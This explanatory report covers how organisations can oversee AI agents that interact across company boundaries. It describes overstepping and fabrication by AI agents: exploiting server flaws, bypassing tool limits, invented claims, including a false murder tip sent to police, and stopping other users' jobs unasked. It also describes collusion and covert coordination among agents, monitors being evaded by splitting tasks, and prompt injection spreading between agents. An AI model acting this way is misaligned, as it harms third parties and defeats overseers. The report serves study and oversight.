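# Oversight of AI agents across organisations: who may see what, and under what rules

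## What each organisation can see when AI agents work together

An AI agent is software in which a language model works through a task in a loop. It plans a step, acts through a tool such as a web browser or a payment service, observes the result and repeats. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, process insurance claims and bargain over prices. When one company's agent deals with another's, the two companies share a process that neither fully controls, and each records only its own side. Oversight across organisations means finding out what the agents in a shared process did, and correcting it where necessary, when several companies each hold part of the evidence.

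For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. They found that organisations still rarely connect agents to one another by design. Often only one side uses an agent. Pactum's agents, for example, negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, but people still represent the suppliers. The technology for agents to deal with each other is further along. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google's common language for agents from different vendors, which had the support of more than 50 partner companies.

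### Terms

The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. The *deployer* is the organisation that runs the agent, for itself or for its users. A retailer that runs its own purchasing agent is both. When a traveller uses a technology company's assistant, the traveller is the principal and the company is the deployer. The deployer need not have built the underlying model. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Microsoft, which puts OpenAI's models into its own products. A *counterparty* is another organisation in the shared process, or that organisation's agent.

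A *trace* is the stored sequence of an agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and observations over one run. A *log* is any stored record of events, and either the agent or the system it acts on can write one. An airline's reservation system logs every ticket it sells, whoever buys it, but only the trace of the buyer's agent shows the steps that led to the purchase.

### A flight booked through three agents

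Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, offer an example small enough to follow in full. A user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which in turn contacts an airline's agent. What comes back is a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user would like a refund but cannot tell which of the three agents was at fault. (The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not adopted it.)

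Different faults could have produced the same ticket. The user's agent might have dropped the word "cheap" when it passed the request on. The agency's agent might have ranked fares by commission. Or the airline's agent might have offered business class because economy had sold out, and neither of the other agents checked.

In the draft's design, each participant records its own conduct. The user's side records prompts and approvals. Each agent records its actions and any authority it passes to another agent. Each outside service records the request as received, regardless of what the agent reports about it.

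A real booking would involve more parties than these. Someone has to take the payment, and each agent's language model may well belong to another company. The table shows what information each party would ordinarily hold if nobody had arranged to share any.

| Party | What it holds | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer of the user's agent | The user's request and approvals; its own agent's trace, including messages to and from the agency | Why the agency's agent chose this fare; anything that passed between agency and airline |
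| Booking agency | The request as it arrived; its own agent's trace; its order to the airline | What the user originally typed; how the airline's agent arrived at its offer |
| Airline | The order as it arrived; its own agent's trace; the ticket and its conditions | The user's wish for a cheap fare, unless the agency passed it on |
| Payment firm | Amount, payer, payee and time | The instruction behind the payment; the other fares on offer |
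| Provider of each model | The text that enters and leaves its model, if it keeps that text | What the agent's other software did with the output; agents that run on other companies' models |

The first three rows follow from Chan and colleagues' rule that a deployer generally has access to everything its agent outputs, while the provider of a tool or service knows only the part that concerns that service. The booking agency is both the deployer of its own agent and a service provider to the user's agent.

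Kühlewind and Birkholz observe that the payment firm's ordinary logs tend to record only that a payment happened, with no link to what the user intended or approved. Newer card schemes add a little information. Reid and colleagues report that a service Mastercard launched in Australia in January 2026 lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made the purchase. They would still not learn what the cardholder had asked for.

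The model provider's row is the least certain. All the text passes through the provider's systems, but some providers offer business customers terms under which they keep logs only briefly or not at all. Chan and colleagues cite a Google provision with a limit of 72 hours. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a company coordinating several agents cannot compel an outside model vendor to hand over the model's reasoning. The deployer's trace can then be blank at the step where the agent chose business class.

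*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. So one model provider could easily serve all three agents in the flight example and process most of their conversation without being a party to the booking.

### Why the records do not combine

A company cannot inspect the design, settings or running state of a counterparty's agent. Each firm's logs, monitoring and identity systems, which register who an agent is and what it may do, also cover only its own side and are not combined with the other firm's by default. Reid and colleagues call this general condition *cross-organisational opacity*.

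Some of these limits on visibility are intentional. Google designed A2A so that agents could collaborate even when they share no memory, tools or context. This is surely part of the appeal for firms that compete or bargain with each other. A travel agency, for example, can order from an airline without exposing its own pricing rules.

The rest comes from how companies build their logging. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the usual layout, in which each agent writes to its own database and no entry points to the entry in another database that caused it. So the logs can all be accurate and still not show what caused what. Even an investigator who obtained all the logs for the flight would have to work out which of the agency's many requests that minute came from this user. Engineers have proposed shared identifiers for this problem. *Auditable Agents* (2026)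 goes further and treats missing or detached logs as a structural feature of realistic deployments.

New designs can still leave the log with one organisation. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a design specifically for agents that work across organisations. The receiving organisation's monitor checks the sender's identity and what the request may do, then writes each action it allows into that organisation's own log. The log is hard to alter unnoticed, which is a real gain, but it still belongs only to the receiving organisation.

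A company may also not know that it is dealing with an AI agent at all. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 agents they reviewed do not disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they are AI. They relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so the finding concerns what companies say about their products.

Reid and colleagues attribute three failures to this opacity. Nobody can trace an outcome back through the chain to its cause. Nobody can watch for patterns across many firms' agents, since each firm sees only its own. And nobody can test the whole system in advance, because no participant can put the others' agents into its test environment. The argument is based on how companies build their systems. It doesn't include a count of investigations that failed because a counterparty's log was unavailable. This is unsurprising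 while so few agents deal with each other directly, but it means the size of the problem in practice is still unknown.

### Three settings

How much of the opacity a company can remove depends on the rules its agents share with the other agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the least governance that any two agents in an interaction have in common.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent. If a single travel company owned all three agents in the flight example, its staff could read all three traces without an outsider's permission. They might still struggle to locate the fault if the company had not designed its logging for that purpose, because someone would have to reconstruct the chain afterwards.

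Under *federated governance*, several organisations run agents under an agreed set of rules. The participants may write the rules together, or an intermediary such as a marketplace may set them as terms of participation. An agreement sets out obligations, liability and how disputes are handled, while shared infrastructure includes message formats, identity registers and monitoring across all participants. Reid and colleagues compare the arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because an international framework covers both. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), the Australian government's summary of the study, gives a travel booking agent that serves a known organisation as one example.

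In *open environments*, no common authority governs the agents that interact. A company cannot be sure whose agent it is dealing with, or whether it is dealing with an agent at all, and Reid and colleagues advise it to assume that any counterparty may be hostile. It can limit its own agent to a narrow set of actions, or it can adopt voluntary standards and deal only with agents that verifiably follow them. Most of the registers and reputation systems needed for the second approach are still immature.

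The links in the flight booking can fall into different settings. The agency and the airline probably have a contract, which makes their link federated. The user's agent may use the agency's public website anonymously, which makes that link open. If the user instead has an account, has accepted the agency's terms and can be relied on to follow them, Reid and colleagues would count that link as federated too. Since the weakest shared rules decide the setting, one anonymous link makes the whole booking open, even if the agency and the airline have a good contract.

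Reid and colleagues use "organisation" to include any unit with its own governing authority, such as a division or a team, so the federated problem can also arise within a single large company.

### The first proposals for visibility

In 2024, when agents still struggled with simple tasks, Chan and colleagues argued for *visibility*, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They examined three ways of getting it.

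An *agent identifier* shows other parties that an agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which one. It can also include details such as the agent's permissions, developer or security test results. The booking agency could use one to learn that software is calling, and on whose behalf.

*Real-time monitoring* checks an agent's actions as they happen and flags or blocks any that break a rule. It doesn't require a stored log, which matters to customers who don't want one, and it works best for clear violations. A price cap on the user's agent could have paused the business-class purchase until the user approved it. A subtler fault, such as a poor-value fare, would probably have gone undetected.

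*Activity logs* keep some of an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. They are useful when harm becomes recognisable only long after the event.

All three measures depend on the deployer, because it already has access to its agent's inputs and outputs. Providers of tools and services can also monitor and keep logs, but only of their own part. When users run agents themselves, on their own hardware or on rented computers, there is no separate deployer to do this work. For those cases, Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies watch for unusually large operations and that services such as banks refuse agents without identifiers. Chan concedes in *Visibility into AI Agents*, a blog post summarising the paper, that visibility is much harder to obtain in such cases.

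The paper notes that some misconduct is visible only across several agents. It gives price collusion as an example and suggests combining information about the agents involved. Under its proposals, a regulator could also use an identifier to find an agent's deployer and ask for an investigation. The paper leaves open who should combine the information when the agents belong to different deployers, and on what authority. Even if all three deployers in the flight example adopted all three measures in full, the user would still face three companies, each with a complete record of its own agent and no obligation to compare it with the others'.

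### Seeing, being entitled to see, having to look, being able to act

Oversight of AI agents raises four questions: whether staff can read the agents' logs, whether they are allowed to, whether someone has the job of doing so, and whether that person can have an agent switched off. Inside one company, the answer to all four is usually yes. Across companies, the answer can be yes to some and no to others, and proposals for oversight often settle only one question while appearing to settle all four.

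Which organisations can technically see an agent's activity depends first on whether a record of it exists. Chan and colleagues note that a deployer may choose not to collect its agent's inputs out of respect for users' privacy. Kühlewind and Birkholz say their architecture does not solve the problem of a service refusing to record what happened at its boundary.

Contracts and law determine who is entitled to see what. A model provider that served all three agents could technically compare the three conversations, but its terms with customers may forbid it even to keep them. The user, who has the most at stake, may have a right to see very little. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for "authorised parties" to be able to reconstruct an agent's decisions and actions, but someone must still decide who is authorised. Access rights also vary in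 extent. Chan and colleagues distinguish between summary statistics, individual records without names, and records that identify people. They separately distinguish between access to everything, access through approved searches, and access to particular records for which the applicant shows a compelling need.

Having the right to look does not oblige anyone to do so. The Singapore document is more specific about duties. It makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents' work, responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across organisations, though not for reading them. This suits a company that engages several agents for one job. It suits the flight example badly, because there each agent simply calls the next. The user's agent starts the chain, but its deployer has no say in how the airline keeps its logs.

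The organisation able to fix a problem may see no reason to act. The airline could cancel the ticket, but its log shows an ordinary sale. The deployer of the user's agent has the original request and can see that something went wrong, but alone it can only suspend its agent, which does not cancel the ticket. Reid and colleagues call this *cross-boundary irreversibility*: once an agent has committed its principal to a deal with another organisation, the principal cannot undo it alone. It needs the counterparty's cooperation, a dispute procedure or the courts, all of which are far slower than the agents.

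## Misbehaviour that one organisation's records do not reveal

The traveller who ended up with a business-class ticket knew that something had gone wrong, but some misbehaviour leaves nothing odd in any one company's records. When a supplier's agent quotes a price and a customer's agent accepts it, both logs show an ordinary sale, even if every supplier in the market has raised its prices in step. How much more an investigator needs to see depends on the misbehaviour. One entry from the other company's records may be enough to expose a false claim, while someone can read every message and still miss hidden coordination.

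### False claims in bargaining

Suppose a seller's agent tells a buyer's agent that another customer has already offered €12 a unit. The buyer's log contains the claim but no evidence to check it against. The seller's trace shows whether the seller had received such an offer. An investigator therefore needs only one record, either from the seller or from the customer who supposedly made the offer. If no offer turns up, someone also has to establish that the seller kept a record of every offer, which is harder.

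Not every false statement breaks a rule. Negotiators routinely understate what they can pay, and a trace that exposes the bluff also reveals the principal's real limit, which the principal had good reason to hide. This is a reason to request only the disputed fact instead of the whole trace.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured something close to deceptive bargaining. It compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent that served everyone. In one of four simulated settings, personal assistants for 4, 8 or 16 people filled a shared food order or arranged a group booking. The researchers counted *fabrications*, meaning claims about a person that the speaking agent's information did not support. At least one occurred in 58% of team episodes with Claude Opus 5 and 53% with Claude Sonnet 5. A Claude model labelled the fabrications, and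 the researchers did not check its labels against human judgement. Because the users were not companies bargaining over money, the figures do not measure how often a company's agent would cheat a supplier. The researchers could count fabrications only because they had every agent's context, which a counterparty would not have.

The same setting shows how one side's log can make an accident look like bad faith. In each scenario one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and another user's agent often placed the order without honouring it. The request had already been sent in 94–99% of the team episodes that ended in an order, but it was in the ordering agent's context when that agent placed the order in only 47–67%. The sender's log would show a request that the other agent apparently ignored, and only the ordering agent's trace would show that the request had arrived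 too late.

### Open and tacit price collusion

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, in which firms communicate or sign an agreement, from tacit collusion, in which they watch and match each other's moves without communicating directly.

If two sellers' agents openly agree to hold a price, each seller's log contains the whole conversation. Either log would be enough to expose both firms, but only if someone other than the sellers sees it, and their customers see only the price.

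Agents can collude tacitly, without discussing prices with each other. Each agent's trace shows that it looked at its rival's last price and decided against a cut because the rival would probably match it. A cautious manager might reason the same way. To recognise the problem, an investigator has to compare all the rivals' prices over time with an estimate of competitive prices.

The best-known field study predates language-model agents. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they looked for abrupt changes in how stations set prices. According to Competition Policy International, a station counted as an adopter if at least two of four markers changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the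 changes came in the summer of 2017. A station's decision to adopt might depend on local conditions, so the researchers used decisions at the brands' headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station had adopted. An early draft put the increase at 9% for stations with competitors, and at 28% in two-station markets where both had adopted. The published paper's abstract gives the same pattern without percentages, so those figures are best treated as rough estimates.

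A station owner who checked the books would have found better margins after buying the software, which would have given little cause for concern. The suspicious pattern appears only when someone compares many local markets. The software vendor might have had a wider view than any station. Harrington (2024) notes that the software of one firm, a2i Systems, was widely used in Germany, and Clark and Ershov (2023) discuss possible collusion with a vendor as the hub and its customers as the spokes. The research team knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any vendor or petrol brand.

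Language models can reach similar results without market-specific training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw the two prices, along with its own sales and profit, and wrote itself plans for the next round. Both agents had instructions to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. They could communicate only through their prices.

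In the main experiment, which ran in December 2023 and January 2024, the agents used GPT-4. The researchers did 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions that differed by a few lines. One set repeated that profit came first, while the other stated that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both produced prices above the competitive level, but the set about profit led to markedly higher prices, sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose.

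To test whether concern about price wars raised prices, the researchers reset runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The price histories were also consistent with this explanation, because agents tended to answer cuts with cuts and increases with increases for several rounds afterwards.

After two years of progress, models newer than GPT-4 evidently still tend to set prices above the competitive level. In February 2026 the same team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, using the instructions that stressed profit. The average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. In separate work the team found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

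A deployer who read its own agent's plans in these experiments would have found advice such as "avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war", which is ordinary commercial caution. Someone with both firms' prices and a decent estimate of costs and demand could tell that customers were overpaying. To find out why, an investigator would also need the instructions both firms gave their agents, since an instruction that looks harmless can change the price.

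Firms can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models with persistent memory divided up the markets for several goods, even without communicating directly. An investigator would need each firm's sales by product to detect this, because a firm that specialises looks normal on its own.

It is uncertain how far the laboratory results carry over to real markets. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found only limited evidence that algorithms favoured collusion in an experiment where people could choose whether to let one set their prices. With this option, prices started higher but fell in later games, as people overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices. A company that lets its agent set prices without human intervention loses this check on high prices.

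### Covert coordination

Agents can also coordinate through messages that look innocent to each company, and may look innocent even to an investigator who holds all the messages. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of coordination inside the models. They train simple classifiers, called *probes*, on a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text.

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, tested ways to detect collusion on four open-weight models, whose internals anyone with a copy can inspect. Committees of four agents voted between two options. In half of the runs, two agents had secret instructions to steer the vote and a private channel to plan in. A probe scored each agent, and the researchers combined the four scores in several ways.

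The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen colluding run higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best methods reached 1.00 on the committees and 0.99 to 1.00 on a card game with hidden signals. They did worse on a more varied set of tasks, including code review and stock promotion. In a test on one model at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the best method caught only 38% of the colluding runs.

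The probes did even worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. In an experiment where two agents approved or rejected each other's work, 229 of 480 rounds involved collusion by the researchers' definition, but the agents explicitly mentioned colluding in only two of them. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance, and the best scored 0.73. Rose and colleagues say it is unclear whether the agents colluded deliberately or judged badly.

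Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a reason to discount the near-perfect scores. They added agents that were told to collude but refused. The published type of probe could not tell these agents from real colluders (AUROC 0.46). Their own improved probe could, but its score fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the agents' context, so it had mostly been detecting the instruction. A different probe, trained on agents' free choices, scored 0.73 without the instruction, so some trace of the decision does exist. That probe was still a weak monitor, catching 45% of attempts with a 1% false alarm rate.

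The agents' conversation revealed even less. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the group's preferred option in public before the vote. The best detector the researchers could build from every agent's public position caught 5% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate. To detect covert coordination before the event, overseers may therefore need to see the internal states of several companies' models, and the methods for reading those states are not yet dependable.

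Covert coordination has also occurred outside research on collusion. Rose and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing exploited a software flaw to open unmonitored channels between themselves. The agents used these channels to coordinate attacks on third parties, and harmed Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investigators could examine the agents' reasoning and collaboration together because all the agents were OpenAI's. If the agents had belonged to five companies, each company would first have had to be persuaded to open its records.

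### Harmful instructions that pass between agents

An agent reads emails, web pages and messages from other agents, and an attacker can plant instructions in any of them. In a *prompt injection*, the agent follows such text as though its own user had written it. An agent that repeats the instruction in its messages can pass it on to another firm's agent. Each firm then sees, at most, what its own agent received, did and sent. To trace the spread, the firms would need to compare the suspicious message, its sender and its time of arrival, but not share customer data or full traces. The comparison would be harder if the instruction were reworded at each step.

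A firm can often detect its own part in a chain of misbehaviour. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 configurations of monitors (separate systems that check an agent's conduct) on about 6,200 transcripts. On prompt injections, monitors that judged the agent's own actions scored up to 0.99 on the same scale as above, while those that judged the content of the conversation fell to 0.52, little better than guessing. But there was little time to react, because the median gap between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and its completion of the attacker's goal was two messages.

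Each transcript covered a single agent, so the benchmark does not measure how fast an instruction would spread between firms. An alarm at one firm protects that firm but does not show where the instruction came from or which other agents have already received it.

### Harm split into innocuous steps

An attacker can also divide a harmful job into requests that each look routine. For example, the attacker might ask one company's agent to list a business's staff, a second company's agent to draft a payroll notice, and a third company's agent to build a web form. Together, the results make up a phishing campaign, but each company's log shows only ordinary office work. An investigator would need a brief description of each request and, above all, some way to tell that all three came from the same source.

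Pramod and colleagues tested this kind of attack with 582 harmful tasks, each divided into between three and thirteen requests. One agent also received every step in this test, so the monitors could read the whole sequence. Action-based monitors separated harmful from harmless sequences well (0.95), but none of the 17 configurations was good at timing. The first alarm tended to fall outside the period between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. A language model generated the agents' replies and the tools' outputs, so the test is probably easier than a real attack would be. Since monitors with the whole sequence struggled to identify the moment of harm, a firm that sees only one of seven requests has very little chance of doing so.

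More data alone may not solve this. Pramod and colleagues describe an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over several software changes. Monitors that only received more history missed it, but one that kept a running account of suspicious signs caught it. Mohsin and Rahman cite a similar result from Makins and colleagues, in which an attack divided among several copies of a model got past monitors that checked each copy separately, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together. Companies lack this knowledge when an attacker uses a different account with each of them.

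### Strain on a shared resource

Several agents can together overload a shared resource even when each agent's demand is reasonable. Each deployer sees only its own agent's use and perhaps some delays. The resource's owner sees the total use, and often each user's share, so detecting the overload may not require organisations to exchange traces.

The owner's figures can still fail to show what went wrong. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' settings, agents for 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for language-model use. In one scenario, four users wanted 288 million tokens (the units of text in which providers measure use) but had only 100 million. A single agent serving all users achieved 64% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5. Teams with one agent per user achieved 30% and 12% respectively, and only 7% and 2% when the agents could not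 exchange messages.

Simple greed does not explain the gap. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25% for one of the GPT models. Lower scores were also associated with more spending on jobs that never finished. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, averaging between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, whereas Opus 5 never did. Yet episodes with this interference usually ended with better results for the group.

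A usage meter would show the spent budget and the cancelled jobs, but not that a trivial job had displaced an urgent one, because each user explained the urgency only to their own agent. Someone has to know the jobs' priorities as well as the total usage. In the experiment, adding a lead agent to direct the others improved the result at every team size, but competing firms are less likely to accept one.

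Separate agents do not always do worse than a single agent. In a simulated clinic where patients' agents competed for appointments, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. The study covered 77 scenarios across four settings and tested up to five models, and the size of the gap between separate agents and a single agent varied by scenario and model.

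Agents can also leave capacity unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to spread their requests over two resources. In one test, each agent in a group got a different random number. Total requests for one resource barely changed (158 against 160 of 216), but requests within the groups became more mixed, and nine groups completed all eight of their jobs. A monitor that saw only the overall total would have missed this improvement, and would also miss a deterioration of the same kind.

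### When less is enough

Much of this misbehaviour can be detected without merging logs. Assad and colleagues did not need any station's internal records, because German petrol prices are public. Idowu and colleagues describe how regulators screen bids and prices in electricity markets and public procurement for suspicious patterns, and some of these methods work even when only some bidders collude. A firm's own monitor can catch an injected instruction. For a company deciding whether to demand access to a counterparty's traces, these easier checks are the sensible place to start.

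Evidence from outcomes comes late. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, a rule that only looked for votes for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Outcomes are also ambiguous, since high prices can reflect high costs rather than collusion.

Publishing more data can also help cartel members check on each other. Idowu and colleagues give the example of container shipping, where the European Commission made companies stop announcing non-binding plans for future price increases.

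### Why pooling weak signals helps

Some misbehaviour leaves a faint mark on every firm's figures and a clear mark on none. The following numbers are an illustration, not data.

Nine firms each count unusual requests from outside agents. The counts vary from day to day, and one standard deviation is the typical size of that variation. One day, every firm's count is one standard deviation above its average. If the variation follows a bell curve, a rise at least that large happens by chance on about one day in six, so no firm would raise an alarm.

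The nine rises are all in the same direction, so they sum to 9 when the counts are added together. The random variations partly cancel, because one firm's quiet day offsets another's busy one. If the variations are independent, the standard deviation of the sum is only √9 = 3. The combined rise is therefore 9/3 = 3 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a rise at least that large on roughly one day in 740.

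The cancellation fails to the extent that the firms' counts rise and fall together anyway. Suppose each pair of firms has a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the sum is then 9, plus 0.3 for each of the 72 ordered pairs, or 30.6 in all. The combined signal is 9/√30.6, which is the same as 3/√(1 + 8 × 0.3), or about 1.6 standard deviations. Chance produces that about one day in 19, and few firms would call in an investigator over it. More participants hardly help:

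| Correlation between firms | Signal from 9 firms | Signal from 100 firms | Limit with any number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Correlation is likely among AI agents. Most prominent agents rely on three model families, so a model update could shift many firms' counts on the same day, as could a holiday sale. Measuring the common cause and subtracting its effect would correct for this. In the example, a perfect correction would raise the signal from 1.6 to about 3.6, because the remaining variation is smaller and independent. Rose and colleagues' detector has the same problem. Two of its methods assume that agents' scores are independent, which they concede will generally not hold.

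Pooling can also hide a problem. If one firm sees a rise of three standard deviations and the other eight see nothing, the combined signal is 3/3 = 1, too small to stand out even though the rise was clear in that firm's own data. Rose and colleagues make the equivalent point about evidence that builds up over time: the sum works best for frequent weak signals and the maximum for rare strong ones. A monitor should track both when it is unclear which kind to expect.

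Banks pool records to find patterns that no single bank can see, and cryptographic methods can compute a total without revealing each firm's figure.

### No view of the whole population

Somebody has to collect the nine counts, make sure the firms count the same thing, and know what a normal total looks like. A public body in Germany gathers petrol station prices, but nobody yet does such population-level monitoring for AI agents across firms.

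The gap matters most in open environments, where Reid and colleagues expect failures across whole populations of agents. Their examples include agents that copy themselves or take over shared infrastructure, and groups of agents that acquire abilities that none has alone and no principal approved. A firm that receives twice as many requests from agents as last month cannot tell from its own log whether agents have become more popular or one agent has made thousands of copies of itself. Reid and colleagues conclude that some of the gaps they identify cannot be closed by individual organisations or voluntary coalitions.

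### Why a deployer may not report its own agent

The company with the best evidence of collusion is often the one that profits from it. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, average profits were about 22% above the competitive level. A manager who sees profits like these has little reason to ask how the agent achieved them, because an inquiry costs money, may end the extra profit and may produce evidence against the company.

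Competition authorities counter this with leniency policies, under which the first cartel member to confess escapes punishment. Idowu and colleagues cite the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel whose members the European Commission fined €2.93 billion. But a firm can only confess to a cartel it knows about. When agents collude tacitly, staff may notice that business is good without knowing about the collusion. Idowu and colleagues suggest that platforms reward the first agent to report a collusive pattern, or introduce agents whose job is to inform on others. They also warn that it can be extremely hard to trace a joint outcome to a particular agent, so even a willing informer may not know which agent to name.

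Lawyers may advise silence too. Fish and colleagues quote a prominent American law firm that tells clients to "not disclose publicly any information about pricing algorithms or pricing tools", because regulators could treat such disclosure as a signal to competitors. Prosecutors, however, have begun to warn companies against blaming their models. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the US Department of Justice, told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." That gives a deployer a reason to understand its own agent, but not necessarily to disclose what it finds.

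## Which parties are in a position to look

A deployer usually has the most complete record of what its agent did and the least reason to publicise it. Other parties see less but may have better reasons to look. The table compares the possible observers, excluding any duties that contracts or laws might add.

| Observer | Main blind spot | What it can do about a finding | What may hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|
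| Deployer | The other side's records and reasons | Stop its own agent; tell those affected | Blame, cost, lost profit |
| Counterparty | Why the agent acted, and for whom | Refuse the deal, block the agent, complain | It may want the deal |
| Platform or orchestration operator | Whatever agents do elsewhere | Slow, suspend or expel agents | It earns money from their activity |
| Model provider | Agents on other companies' models; text it has deleted | Block a request, close an account, warn a victim | The suspect is a paying customer |
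| Payment network | The buyer's instructions; anything that involves no payment | Decline a payment, sometimes reverse one | It earns fees on payments |
| Independent assessor | Everything outside the company that let it in | Publish its findings, advise the company | It needs the company's permission to return |
| Public authority | Whatever nobody reports to it | Investigate or punish, where the law allows | It relies on companies for information |
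| Outsider who is harmed | Often, that an agent was involved at all | Complain, sue, go to the press | Little, but it gains by blaming whoever can pay |

### The deployer and the false murder tip

In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its own agents had misbehaved on other organisations' websites and servers during tests and everyday work. In some cases Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or reached data that the owner had put behind a fee or an access token. In others it used link-shortening services to get around the limits on its browsing tool, or sent a sensitive form it should not have submitted.

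Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page had a Philadelphia police form asking the public for information about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the relevant part of Anthropic's report. The instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying anything or sending anything destructive, but they did not forbid it to fill in and send forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

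Claude sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which cites a local television station. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic published its report two days later.

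Each organisation therefore had evidence for the whole period. The police had the tip, but it looked like a message from a member of the public. Anthropic had the trace, which was enough on its own to show that a model had invented the story, but nobody there noticed for 72 days.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police called Anthropic's delay "unacceptable". If the September date is right, detection took 72 of the 81 days that passed before the police heard. A rule requiring companies to report such incidents immediately would have shortened the delay by nine days at most.

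The harm was small, partly by luck. If the tip had not ended up as spam, detectives might have looked for a witness who did not exist. The victim's family also had an interest in the case but had no records. Anthropic judged that every case it had found had minimal real-world impact. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders mostly have to accept Anthropic's description of the harm. The Philadelphia case is an exception because the police issued their own statement.

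### Why a deployer can miss what is in its own traces

Anthropic had already had more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests built by a partner company. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

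Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident dating from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

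Few deployers will be in a better position to investigate than Anthropic, which held all the transcripts, knew roughly what it was looking for and had specialists to do the work. Anthropic still took about seven months to find the January incident. A retailer with one purchasing agent is unlikely to do better. The owners of the systems that Claude entered had their own logs, but it was Anthropic that traced the incidents to Claude and notified the affected parties.

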